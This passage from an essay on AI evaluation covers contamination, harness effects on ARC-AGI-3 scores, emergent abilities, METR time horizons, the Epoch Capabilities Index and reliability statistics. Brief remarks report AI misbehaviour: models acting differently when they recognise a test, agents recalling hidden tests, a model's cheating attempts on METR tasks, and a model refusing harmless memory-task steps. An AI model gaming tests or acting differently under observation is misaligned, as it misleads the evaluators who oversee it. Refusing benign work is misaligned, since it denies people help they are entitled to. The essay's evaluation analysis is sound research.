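*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) deals with this by testing systems on 68 conjectures that nobody is known to have proved or disproved, so there is no answer key to leak. Systems have to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A faulty argument will not pass, though somebody still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and four other systems solved none.

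Even here, Adamczewski and Bloom do not claim to have eliminated contamination, which they treat as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a model copies a solution from an obscure paper. Towards the other, it combines known results in a new way, as mathematicians often do. It can be hard to judge where a particular proof falls in this range. The method also suits few other abilities, because a computer cannot check a diagnosis or a business plan the way it checks a proof.

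Some developers may have access to a test's private questions. Most developers have seen only twelve FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI commissioned the original 300 and has access to the problems and solutions apart from a holdout set, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Testing can also expose private questions, because testers have to send them to any model that runs on a company's computers, and the company could keep them. Qin and colleagues report signs that some agents already recall hidden tests.

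If a test is public, outsiders can look for faulty questions, but builders can design a system to pass it. Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, publishes all the tests and accepts that a pass means something only if the system's developers did not know them, while a failure is informative either way. A pass on a private test is more convincing, but outsiders have to trust the people who wrote and marked the test. Experts wrote FrontierMath's problems, which were mostly private, and 42 per cent of the problems still needed correction or removal.

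Keeping the questions secret also does not stop a system from using clues in the wording or exploiting the scoring rule, since both methods work on questions it has never seen. Secrecy does not change what the questions measure either, so a new medical licensing exam would still not test how well a system interviews a patient.

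## How can a test miss an ability that a system has?

Contamination and shortcuts make a system look better than it is, but a test can also make it look worse if the test conditions prevent it from showing an ability it has.

### Knowing and doing

Psychologists have the same problem with babies. Babies drop their toys without seeming to worry about what will happen to the toys, which might mean that they don't know unsupported objects fall, or that they can't control their hands well. To find out, researchers showed babies puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

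*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses this example to explain the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a creature knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. The babies knew something about gravity, but dropping toys was a poor way to show it. Competence is close to what AI researchers call capability.

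Removing an obstacle doesn't always reveal an ability. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar. This failure made it more likely that he lacked the capacity for language itself.

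*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives three reasons why an AI model might fail a single question despite having the ability: its output varies from run to run, the question may be ambiguous, or the marking software may misread the answer. A model may also refuse to answer. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 could remember a fact and use it later. The model refused a few steps, nearly all in episodes set in an imaginary laboratory that stored biological samples. Those refusals counted as failures, although they had nothing to do with memory. A system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

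### What counts as having an ability?

On a common philosophical analysis, a person can swim if she would swim were she to try. Similarly, an AI system has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed whenever it tried to do the task. "Trying" here means that the best explanation of the system's output is that it was directed at that task, which doesn't require a conscious intention. A tester can check this by changing the question. If the system is diagnosing a patient, its answer should change when the symptoms change but not when only the wording does.

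On this account, one failure is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability, because the system may not have been attempting the task, or it might succeed reliably with another prompt or harness. Nobody can test every prompt and harness, so it is much easier to show that an ability is present than that it is absent.

The account has to limit what counts as a suitable condition. If a prompt says that the patient has measles and then asks for the diagnosis, nearly any language model will get it right. If testers could give unlimited help like this, nearly every model would count as able to diagnose every disease, and we would learn nothing about a model by saying it had the ability. The account rules this case out by requiring that the model be trying to diagnose. Here the model is only copying, and it would still answer "measles" if the symptoms changed.

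Help that supplies part of the method is harder to judge. A prompt might list the questions an experienced doctor would ask and explain how to weigh each reply. The model would still have to work out the diagnosis, but the prompt's author would have done much of the thinking. There is no agreed limit on how much of this help is acceptable. At a minimum, the tester should state what help the system received and check that the same help also works on cases its author had not seen.

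### The same model with a better memory

The ARC-AGI-3 games show how much a harness can affect a score. With the official harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the 25 public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this result to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

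OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used "compaction", which replaces a long history with a summary. The score rose to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. The model was the same, so the official result had understated its ability.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the model's visible replies, which can include notes to itself, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses the model provider's own features to preserve the reasoning and compact long conversations. The table shows each run's score and cost at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

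| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With the Adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference to the score, and the lowest score was 34 points above the best score with the Standard harness. The Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level.

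With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps, but we can't confirm this from the scores alone.

Comparisons between models can mislead if the scores come from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra therefore improved on Sol by 55 points on the same harness, and the other 37 points of the reported gap came from changing the harness.

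### Which memories mattered?

The harnesses differ in several ways at once, so Lencevicius, a researcher at Microsoft, tried to separate the effects of these differences. His first experiment used an artificial task. A model learned a fact, carried out some routine steps, and then had to choose the fact from ten options. One harness kept the whole history and the other dropped the oldest part.

Losing part of the history greatly reduced success only when the model couldn't look up the missing fact again. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna succeeded in all 200 episodes of the main test with the full history, and in all 200 with the shortened history if it could look the fact up. When it couldn't, it succeeded in only 15, slightly worse than guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern, except that it gave no answer when it couldn't look the fact up, so it scored zero.

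This matters in ARC-AGI-3 because a player has to work out the rules during the game and can't look them up. Lencevicius ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games and found a 63-point gap between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86 per cent of the gap when the model was still invited to take notes. Without that invitation, summaries closed only 43 per cent, and preserving the model's private reasoning then closed the rest. Notes and preserved reasoning seem to be partial substitutes, since either can carry a discovery from one turn to the next.

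These percentages are rough because they come from one run per harness and game, but they suggest that the effect is not limited to OpenAI's models. OpenAI sells the features it recommended, so evidence from another company's model is useful.

### A neutral harness or a tailored one?

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for managing long conversations.

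ARC Prize originally used only a neutral setup for its official leaderboard. The tester gave the models no tools and told them in a short prompt that they were playing a game, that they should win, and that their reply would be carried to the next turn. *ARC-AGI-3* defends this setup by arguing that a future AGI should not need outside help designed for a particular task. A fixed setup also makes it harder for a company to rerun a test under different conditions until the score improves, a practice that two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW call "benchmaxxing".

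OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings people use in practice. Its models learn during training to build on their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex preserve. The Standard harness removes that reasoning. This may make a comparison unfair even when both models use the same harness, because a model that does most of its thinking privately loses more than one that writes its thoughts in its replies.

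The Adapter's help is also modest in that it contains no information about the games and preserves only what the model has seen or worked out for itself. People remember their earlier thoughts without writing them down, and they would probably play much worse if they forgot their plans after every move. Astra's 99.9 per cent is therefore hard to dismiss as the result of outside help.

The Standard score is still useful because it reflects how well a system decides what to write down. A system that leaves out an important fact will have trouble with any job that lasts longer than its memory. But a builder who wants to know whether a system can learn these games should give more weight to the Adapter score, as long as customers will have the same memory features.

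### How much help is too much?

A harness designed for this kind of task can raise scores much further. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1 per cent on the 25 public games with a harness that gave it a memory system and had it build a working model of each game. This was 6.4 times its official score and more than twice its score with OpenAI's two settings. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 per cent, cleared every level with another Nvidia harness.

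The harness may have produced these gains by bringing out an ability the model already had, or by supplying a strategy that its designers devised and the model would not have found. An extreme case of the second is ARC Prize's program that wins every public game by replaying human moves. Nvidia's agents still had to discover the rules for themselves, so their results are much better evidence of ability. But the public games are easier than the secret ones, and anyone designing a harness can study them.

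ARC Prize tested whether such help works on unfamiliar games. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tried them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on one game left it at zero on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that specially engineered harnesses are not useful for measuring progress towards AGI. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such examples, because a later harness might work on most games. But the approach is sound, since a builder learns little about the system's own abilities from help that works only where its designer has practised.

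Another approach is to let the system design its own harness. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, gave models a fixed starting program for writing code. Each model built a complete harness, used it to play five development games, and revised all the code twice. The 27 lineages, each made up of a first harness and its revisions, had scores ranging from zero to nearly perfect. Even when a model built a strong harness, its revisions did not reliably work on other games or preserve what the earlier version could do. A good score is easier to credit to the model here because no person supplied the strategy.

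The boundary between model and harness also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Outside researchers first applied the technique to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. A test that initially excluded it as outside help would have had to accept it as part of the model a few years later.

### Fair comparisons with people

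A test can also miss an ability that a person has. In the human study for ARC-AGI-3, participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. A few misunderstood the incentive, rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones. ARC Prize excluded those sessions because results from people who make little effort are poor evidence of what people can do.

The remaining conditions still differed from those for AI systems:

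- **Time.** After 20 minutes, testers asked people to finish the game, and they stopped everyone at 30. Systems had a limit on their moves but not on their thinking time.
- **Payment.** People earned the bonus for completing a game, however many moves they took. Some might have played more economically if the bonus had depended on it, which would have made the baseline harder to beat.
- **Tools.** People had no scratch pad or means of running code. In a separate test with both, Astra wrote programs to search for routes through a maze and predict the movements of its guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.
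- **Instructions.** Nobody explained the rules to either people or models. OpenAI notes that models were not told how the test would score them, so they did not know that extra moves would cost points.

The choice of human baseline matters as much as these conditions. People can collectively solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the official records of play that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 per cent looks poor beside a perfect score but fairly close to that average. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

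"Human performance" can mean different things even within one paper. *VISTA* (2026), which tests another harness, compares its results with people's on three benchmarks. It uses first-time players as the reference for ARC-AGI-3, the median of online participants for another set of games, and the average accuracy of 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, for a set of visual puzzles. A system could beat one of these groups and lose to another without any change in its ability.

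Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: limit machines as people are limited, limit people as machines are limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it. An experiment on image recognition used the second method. Some older systems confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These systems had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer that a picture showed nothing in particular. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict, so part of the apparent difference had come from the answers each was allowed to give.

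### When a failure is real

Sometimes a system fails a test because it lacks the ability being tested. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine image-recognition networks were shown simple shapes. They easily learned to judge whether two shapes were touching or whether one enclosed the other, but they did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People find all three tasks easy. The networks could process the images and give answers in the required form, so they probably failed because they couldn't learn that relation efficiently. We can't infer from this whether newer systems with different designs could learn it.

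Lencevicius used a similar check. When the harness repeated the missing fact just before gpt-6-luna needed it, the model succeeded every time. Its earlier failures therefore came from losing the fact, not from misunderstanding the task.

A team testing a diagnostic system could do the same. If the system interviews a patient and reaches the wrong diagnosis, the team can give it the symptom it failed to ask about and run the case again. If the system then gets the diagnosis right, the team should work on how it questions patients before adding to its medical knowledge.

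## Can a builder measure how far along the project is?

A team that finds the weak part of a diagnostic system knows what to work on next, but not how much work remains. People who fund a project for years want evidence that it is getting closer to its goal. In *AGI Intelligence Testing*, Goertzel (2008) thought it fairly easy to tell when a system had reached human level, but much harder to judge progress before that point. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, which he co-authored, calls a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI practically impossible because human abilities are so varied.

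### Why a nearly finished system might do almost nothing

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suggest that the difficulty might come from the nature of general intelligence rather than a lack of good tests. They call a system's overall behaviour "tricky" if it depends heavily on small details of the system's construction, and they suspect that general intelligence is tricky when computing power is limited.

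One reason could be cognitive synergy, which *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defines as mental processes helping each other when they get stuck. For example, a reasoning process with too many possibilities to check might retrieve a similar past case from memory. Goertzel and Wigmore imagine a human-level system that needs ten components working together in this way. The system works with all ten, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven.

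Suppose, for example, that a task needs all ten components and that they fail independently. If each works 70 per cent of the time, all ten work together 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent, of the time. At 90 per cent each, the figure is about 35 per cent, and at 97 per cent it is about 74 per cent. A team could therefore do a great deal of work to bring every component up to 70 per cent and still have a system that almost always fails the task.

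Finally, Goertzel and Wigmore suppose that for any given task, somebody could write a narrow program that is simpler than six of the ten components and does the task better. They find this plausible because a component that has to work with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone, as they found in their own project, OpenCog. If they are right, a partly built general system will lose to some narrow program on every intermediate test. They therefore advise developers not to worry much about producing impressive results along the way.

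They admit that they have proved nothing. Their comparison with two-thirds of a brain, which "may not be much use", is also open to question. Tom Michael, a reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment, replied that planning needs several processes at once, so damage in various places can disrupt it. But he added that damage to one small area can cause a rare and specific symptom, which suggests that some parts matter much less to the whole.

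A better objection comes from evolution. In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Rohrer wanted a test that gives meaningful results for both primitive and advanced systems. Testers could compare machines with children of different ages, or with other species, and raise the standard gradually while keeping the tasks broad. Rohrer points out that animal intelligence developed in a similar way. Each of our ancestors had to survive on the intelligence it had, so useful intermediate stages must be possible. Goertzel and Wigmore could answer that a mouse has a complete mind of a simpler kind, which differs from a human mind with four components missing. If so, a team that builds whole but weak systems first can measure its progress more easily than one that builds a powerful system part by part.

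The synergy argument has a serious weakness, because a team whose project will never succeed can also use it. A team that still needs three more components to succeed will have poor results, and so will a team whose components will never work together. Both can say they expected poor results. Goertzel and Wigmore insist that they are not trying to avoid tests and would welcome a good one, but their sincerity does not help a funder tell the two projects apart.

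In the discussion below the post, Goertzel accepted that a team can measure progress within its own approach if it assumes the approach is sound. A team could use this to test for synergy between components by switching one off and checking whether the others get stuck more often. If nothing changes, the components are not helping each other, and the team can't use synergy to explain a lack of measurable progress. Goertzel also made the testable prediction that most AGI programs would do very badly on a wide variety of unfamiliar tasks until they reached a critical level of completeness, and would then improve in one large jump, which he called the "AGI Sputnik Moment".

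### Why an early success might lead nowhere

The opposite mistake is to treat every success as progress towards the goal. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, calls this the first-step fallacy, a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus used it to criticise the belief that AI research had been moving along a continuum since its first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counted as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

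A tester could measure precisely how much closer a monkey gets to the moon by climbing a tree, but the measurement would be misleading because climbing trees will never get it there. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* quotes a more practical version of this warning, that a design that meets some of the requirements for AGI may be impossible to extend to the rest without losing the ones it already meets.

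Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, discussed the sentence "The box was in the pen" (Bar-Hillel, 1960). It comes from a short story about a child looking for his toy box. A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. Translation programs of the time lacked this knowledge, and better dictionaries and grammar rules would not supply it. When he put this to colleagues, they first asked why they couldn't build a system that had the knowledge.

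Bar-Hillel thought that was hopeless, and for decades he seemed to be right. Language models can now translate such sentences, but they learned to do so from enormous quantities of text, not from hand-written rules like those of the 1950s. He was right that the early programs were not most of the way to good translation, but wrong to conclude that the obstacle was permanent. Finding a limit in the current method does not show a builder that the goal is out of reach.

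### What happened with language models

The history of large language models suggests that neither warning is always right. If both were, a builder could learn almost nothing from intermediate results, because neither failure nor success would show whether the project was on track.

Nobody assembled language models from components designed to help each other, yet successive versions became useful for more tasks. In 2015, Goertzel wrote that no one had achieved complex language processing with a purely "subsymbolic" system, such as a neural network. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) conceded that this was no longer true, but he still did not think that gradually improving language models was a practical way to reach human-level AGI. He described them as "closed-scope" systems, limited to the kinds of task that people have already demonstrated on the internet, though there are so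 many of these that the models don't look narrow.

On this view, language models are the narrow competitors that Goertzel and Wigmore expected to beat an unfinished AGI. This defence is consistent, but it makes the synergy argument very hard to refute, because its supporters could call any steadily improving system narrow. It would be fairer to test the models outside the scope Goertzel described. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against his view, though games with fixed rules offer only a limited kind of novelty.

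Early successes also have a mixed record of leading to more general systems. Mitchell lists three systems that people hailed as first steps or as steps towards something more general: Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3. Deep Blue's way of playing chess did not lead to a general system. GPT-3's successors, which kept much of its basic design, can do far more than it could. Both early successes were real, but a builder could not have known from the score alone which design would keep improving.

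### Did new abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers later reported jumps in language models similar to the sudden one Goertzel expected. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero even as their training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, but the score rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Google's LaMDA made a similar jump, but only at 68 billion parameters.

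One of their examples shows how a builder could have given up on a design too early. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on the main version of the test. Its developers suggested that the design or the training method might be the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the major design changes they had suggested.

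In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way answers were scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a mark only if all ten are right. As with the ten components, a model that gets each digit right 70 per cent of the time will score 3 per cent, and one that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time will score 35 per cent. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a jump in the final score. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the effect depends partly on testing only a few points along the curve. When Schaeffer and his colleagues used scores that gave credit for smaller improvements, most of the curves became smooth, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). They accepted that some jumps might still be real.

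Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that on six of the tasks, small models were already assigning more probability to the right answer while their official scores stayed near chance. They thought all-or-nothing marking didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose between options.

Later experiments support them on that point. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two large multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy and the probability each model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. Both measures began to improve only when the model's training loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level.

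Chance also affects whether and when a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models of the same size trained from different random starting points. On an addition task, their results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average, even with a gradual measure of error. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) similarly studied small language models, with ten random starts for each of five sizes. Abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times during training, when a model learned which earlier words it needed to use. A company that trains only one very large model cannot tell how much of a new ability is due to the model's size and how much to chance.

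In some cases, a threshold is unavoidable. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design for a language model, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, and no change in scoring would let a model with fewer layers pass. But much of the evidence for real jumps in ability comes from small models or artificial tasks, so it doesn't show how common they are in the largest systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested.

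A builder needs more than a pass-or-fail score to measure progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends giving partial credit, separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and looking inside the model for changes that come before the visible jump. Partial credit lets a team distinguish a model that gets nine digits right from one that gets none, although both score zero on a pass-or-fail test. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if the jump disappears under a finer measure. An accountant who needs the whole number to be right would still see a jump.

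### How long a task can the system complete?

METR's time horizon is a graded measure that people can understand without knowing any benchmark's details. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person from a few seconds to many hours. It times skilled people on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so that one very slow person does not dominate the result. When it has no suitable human attempt, it estimates the time.

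The system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- t is the time that the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the system's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent.
- β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a system has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. The curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success on a two-hour task, 77 per cent on a half-hour task and 23 per cent on an eight-hour task. METR also reports a shorter horizon for 80 per cent success. The system may finish a task much sooner than a person would.

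METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because few of them are that long. To estimate a horizon well, it needs tasks on both sides of the point where the system starts to fail. With the same β, a system with a horizon of 30 hours should pass about 76 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 300 hours should pass about 96 per cent. If the test included only ten eight-hour tasks and nothing longer, passing two more of them could raise the estimate from 30 hours to 300. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the cheating attempts added more uncertainty.

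The time horizon is good evidence of progress on the kind of work METR tests, within the range its tasks cover. But a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do half of everything that takes a person ten hours. METR needs tasks with clear instructions and results it can score, whereas a manager might spend ten hours finding out what a client wants. The human times also depend on who does the work. A programmer who has maintained software for years may need 20 minutes for a repair that takes a newcomer all afternoon.

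The horizon can also grow much faster than the system's reliability. As a simplified example, suppose a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If it gets through each hour safely 90 per cent of the time, its horizon is 6.6 hours, and at 99 per cent it is 69 hours. The hourly success rate has risen by only nine percentage points, but the risk of failure has fallen to a tenth, which makes the horizon about ten times longer. As with the ten components, a modest improvement in each part can greatly improve the whole, so doubling the horizon doesn't mean that the system has become twice as intelligent or that the remaining distance to AGI has halved.

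No point on this scale marks AGI. A team could choose a month, arguing that most jobs consist of shorter assignments, but somebody else could choose a day or ten years. A system with a month-long horizon in programming might also be unable to interview a patient. The team would have to take the end point from its own definition of AGI, then collect tasks of that length from every kind of work the definition covers.

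### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader because it combines many benchmarks. A plain average would not work. Older models have often never taken the newer tests, and a score of 60 per cent means much more on a hard test than on an easy one. Epoch AI therefore estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together, using a method similar to one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

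score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

For example, suppose that α is 1 for two benchmarks. On the easy one, an old model scores 50 per cent and a middle model scores 88. On the hard one, the middle model scores 50 and a new model scores 88. A rise from 50 to 88 per cent corresponds to two units of capability, so the new model is four units above the old one. We can compare the old and new models without a shared benchmark because the middle model was tested on both benchmarks.

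This lets Epoch AI follow progress for years, even as models reach the top of one benchmark after another. It also lets a builder check whether a new model improved more than its predecessor did, which a single saturated benchmark could not show. The comparison still requires some tests that the best models have not mastered, because the curve is almost flat near 100 per cent, so a tiny difference in score there can imply a large difference in capability.

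The index could rise smoothly even if each of 30 abilities appeared suddenly, as long as they appeared at different times. The formula also gives each model a single capability score, so it cannot show that a model such as GPT-5 is stronger in some areas than in others.

The units are arbitrary as well. Adding ten to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The numbers look like IQ scores, but 100 is not the human average, and no number stands for AGI.

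A team could try to add an end point to the scale by giving people the same benchmarks and including their scores. This would show how the system compares with people on those tests. But Q-learning matched university researchers in the earlier experiment, so the result may not mean much more than that.

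## How much testing shows that a system is reliable, and does it carry over to real work?

A team may know where its system stands on a capability scale and still know little about how often it will fail. Suppose one diagnostic system gets one case in a hundred wrong and another gets one in a thousand wrong. The first has about a 60 per cent chance of completing a 50-case test without a mistake, and the second has about a 95 per cent chance. Passing the test therefore does little to distinguish them, although a hospital with 10,000 patients a year would see about 100 errors from the first and 10 from the second.

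### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system's true failure rate is p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When a system does complete n trials without a failure, statisticians rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would make this less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they can't rule out is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim a failure rate below about 1 per cent. To claim a rate below 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000.

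If the system fails once, the team needs about 470 trials instead of 300 to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The team also cannot keep restarting the test until it gets a run without a failure. A system with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of a clean run of 300 trials, but ten attempts raise the chance of at least one clean run to about 40 per cent.

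Some well-known benchmarks are too small to support claims like these. A system that won all 55 semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3 could still lose just over 5 per cent of games of the same kind.

The trials must be "of the same kind" as the system's later work because the calculation treats them as random draws from that work. A team that tests 3,000 cases from a city hospital learns how well the system diagnoses patients like those. Suppose it then sells the system to rural clinics, where 5 per cent of patients have conditions that never occur at the city hospital, and the system misdiagnoses a fifth of them. Those errors alone make the overall failure rate 1 per cent, ten times the limit the team thought it had established, and testing another 30,000 cases from the city hospital would not reveal the problem.

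Repeating cases causes a similar difficulty. If the team runs 30 patients' cases ten times each, it learns a lot from the 300 results about how consistently the system handles those patients, but much less about how it handles others. An updated model is also, strictly speaking, a new system, so the old trials support claims about it only if the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

### One success or five in a row

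A team also has to decide whether the system must get a task right at least once or every time. The table shows how much the chances of meeting those two standards differ if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Success rate per attempt | At least once in five attempts | All five times |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% |

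A system that succeeds 70 per cent of the time can be useful for finding mathematical proofs, because a computer can check each attempt and discard the bad ones. A company can't rely on the same success rate for its payroll unless somebody can tell which attempts are correct.

Real attempts are seldom independent in this sense, because some tasks are harder than others. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 96 per cent within four. Most of Sol's failures were on tasks it could not solve in four attempts, so its builders would gain more by changing the model than by running it again. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0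 per cent in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four, so most of its failures were on tasks it could solve with more attempts.

Builders also publish results for repeated success, though less often. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. A customer who runs each analysis once would also want to know its average accuracy on a single attempt, which could be anywhere from 62.5 per cent, if it failed the remaining questions every time, to about 91 per cent, if the questions were equally hard.

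The time horizon also depends strongly on how reliable the tester requires the system to be. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. Both figures come from the same fitted curve, but the first is about eleven times the second. Extending the curve to 99 per cent would give a horizon of about seven seconds. We can't take that figure literally, because a few faulty tasks can distort the top of the curve, and a direct measurement would need hundreds of trials at each length. Still, a 50 per cent horizon of several hours is no evidence that a manager can hand over a morning's work without checking it.

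### The best of twenty reruns

Publishing only the best of many runs can raise a score considerably. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the system has an even chance of getting each one right. Its true score is 50, but scores on single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 20 runs will average about 59.

On a test with 10,000 questions, the same trick would add less than one point, so it matters most on small tests. It also adds less when the system always gets some questions right or always gets some wrong, since only the other questions vary between runs. A team can avoid the problem by reporting the average of all its runs. If it wants to try several settings, it can choose the best on one set of questions and report the score on another.

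The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a builder has done this. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI had changed several results after publishing them. The last column gives the figures as they stood when her article appeared, the day after the launch.

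| Result | First version | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

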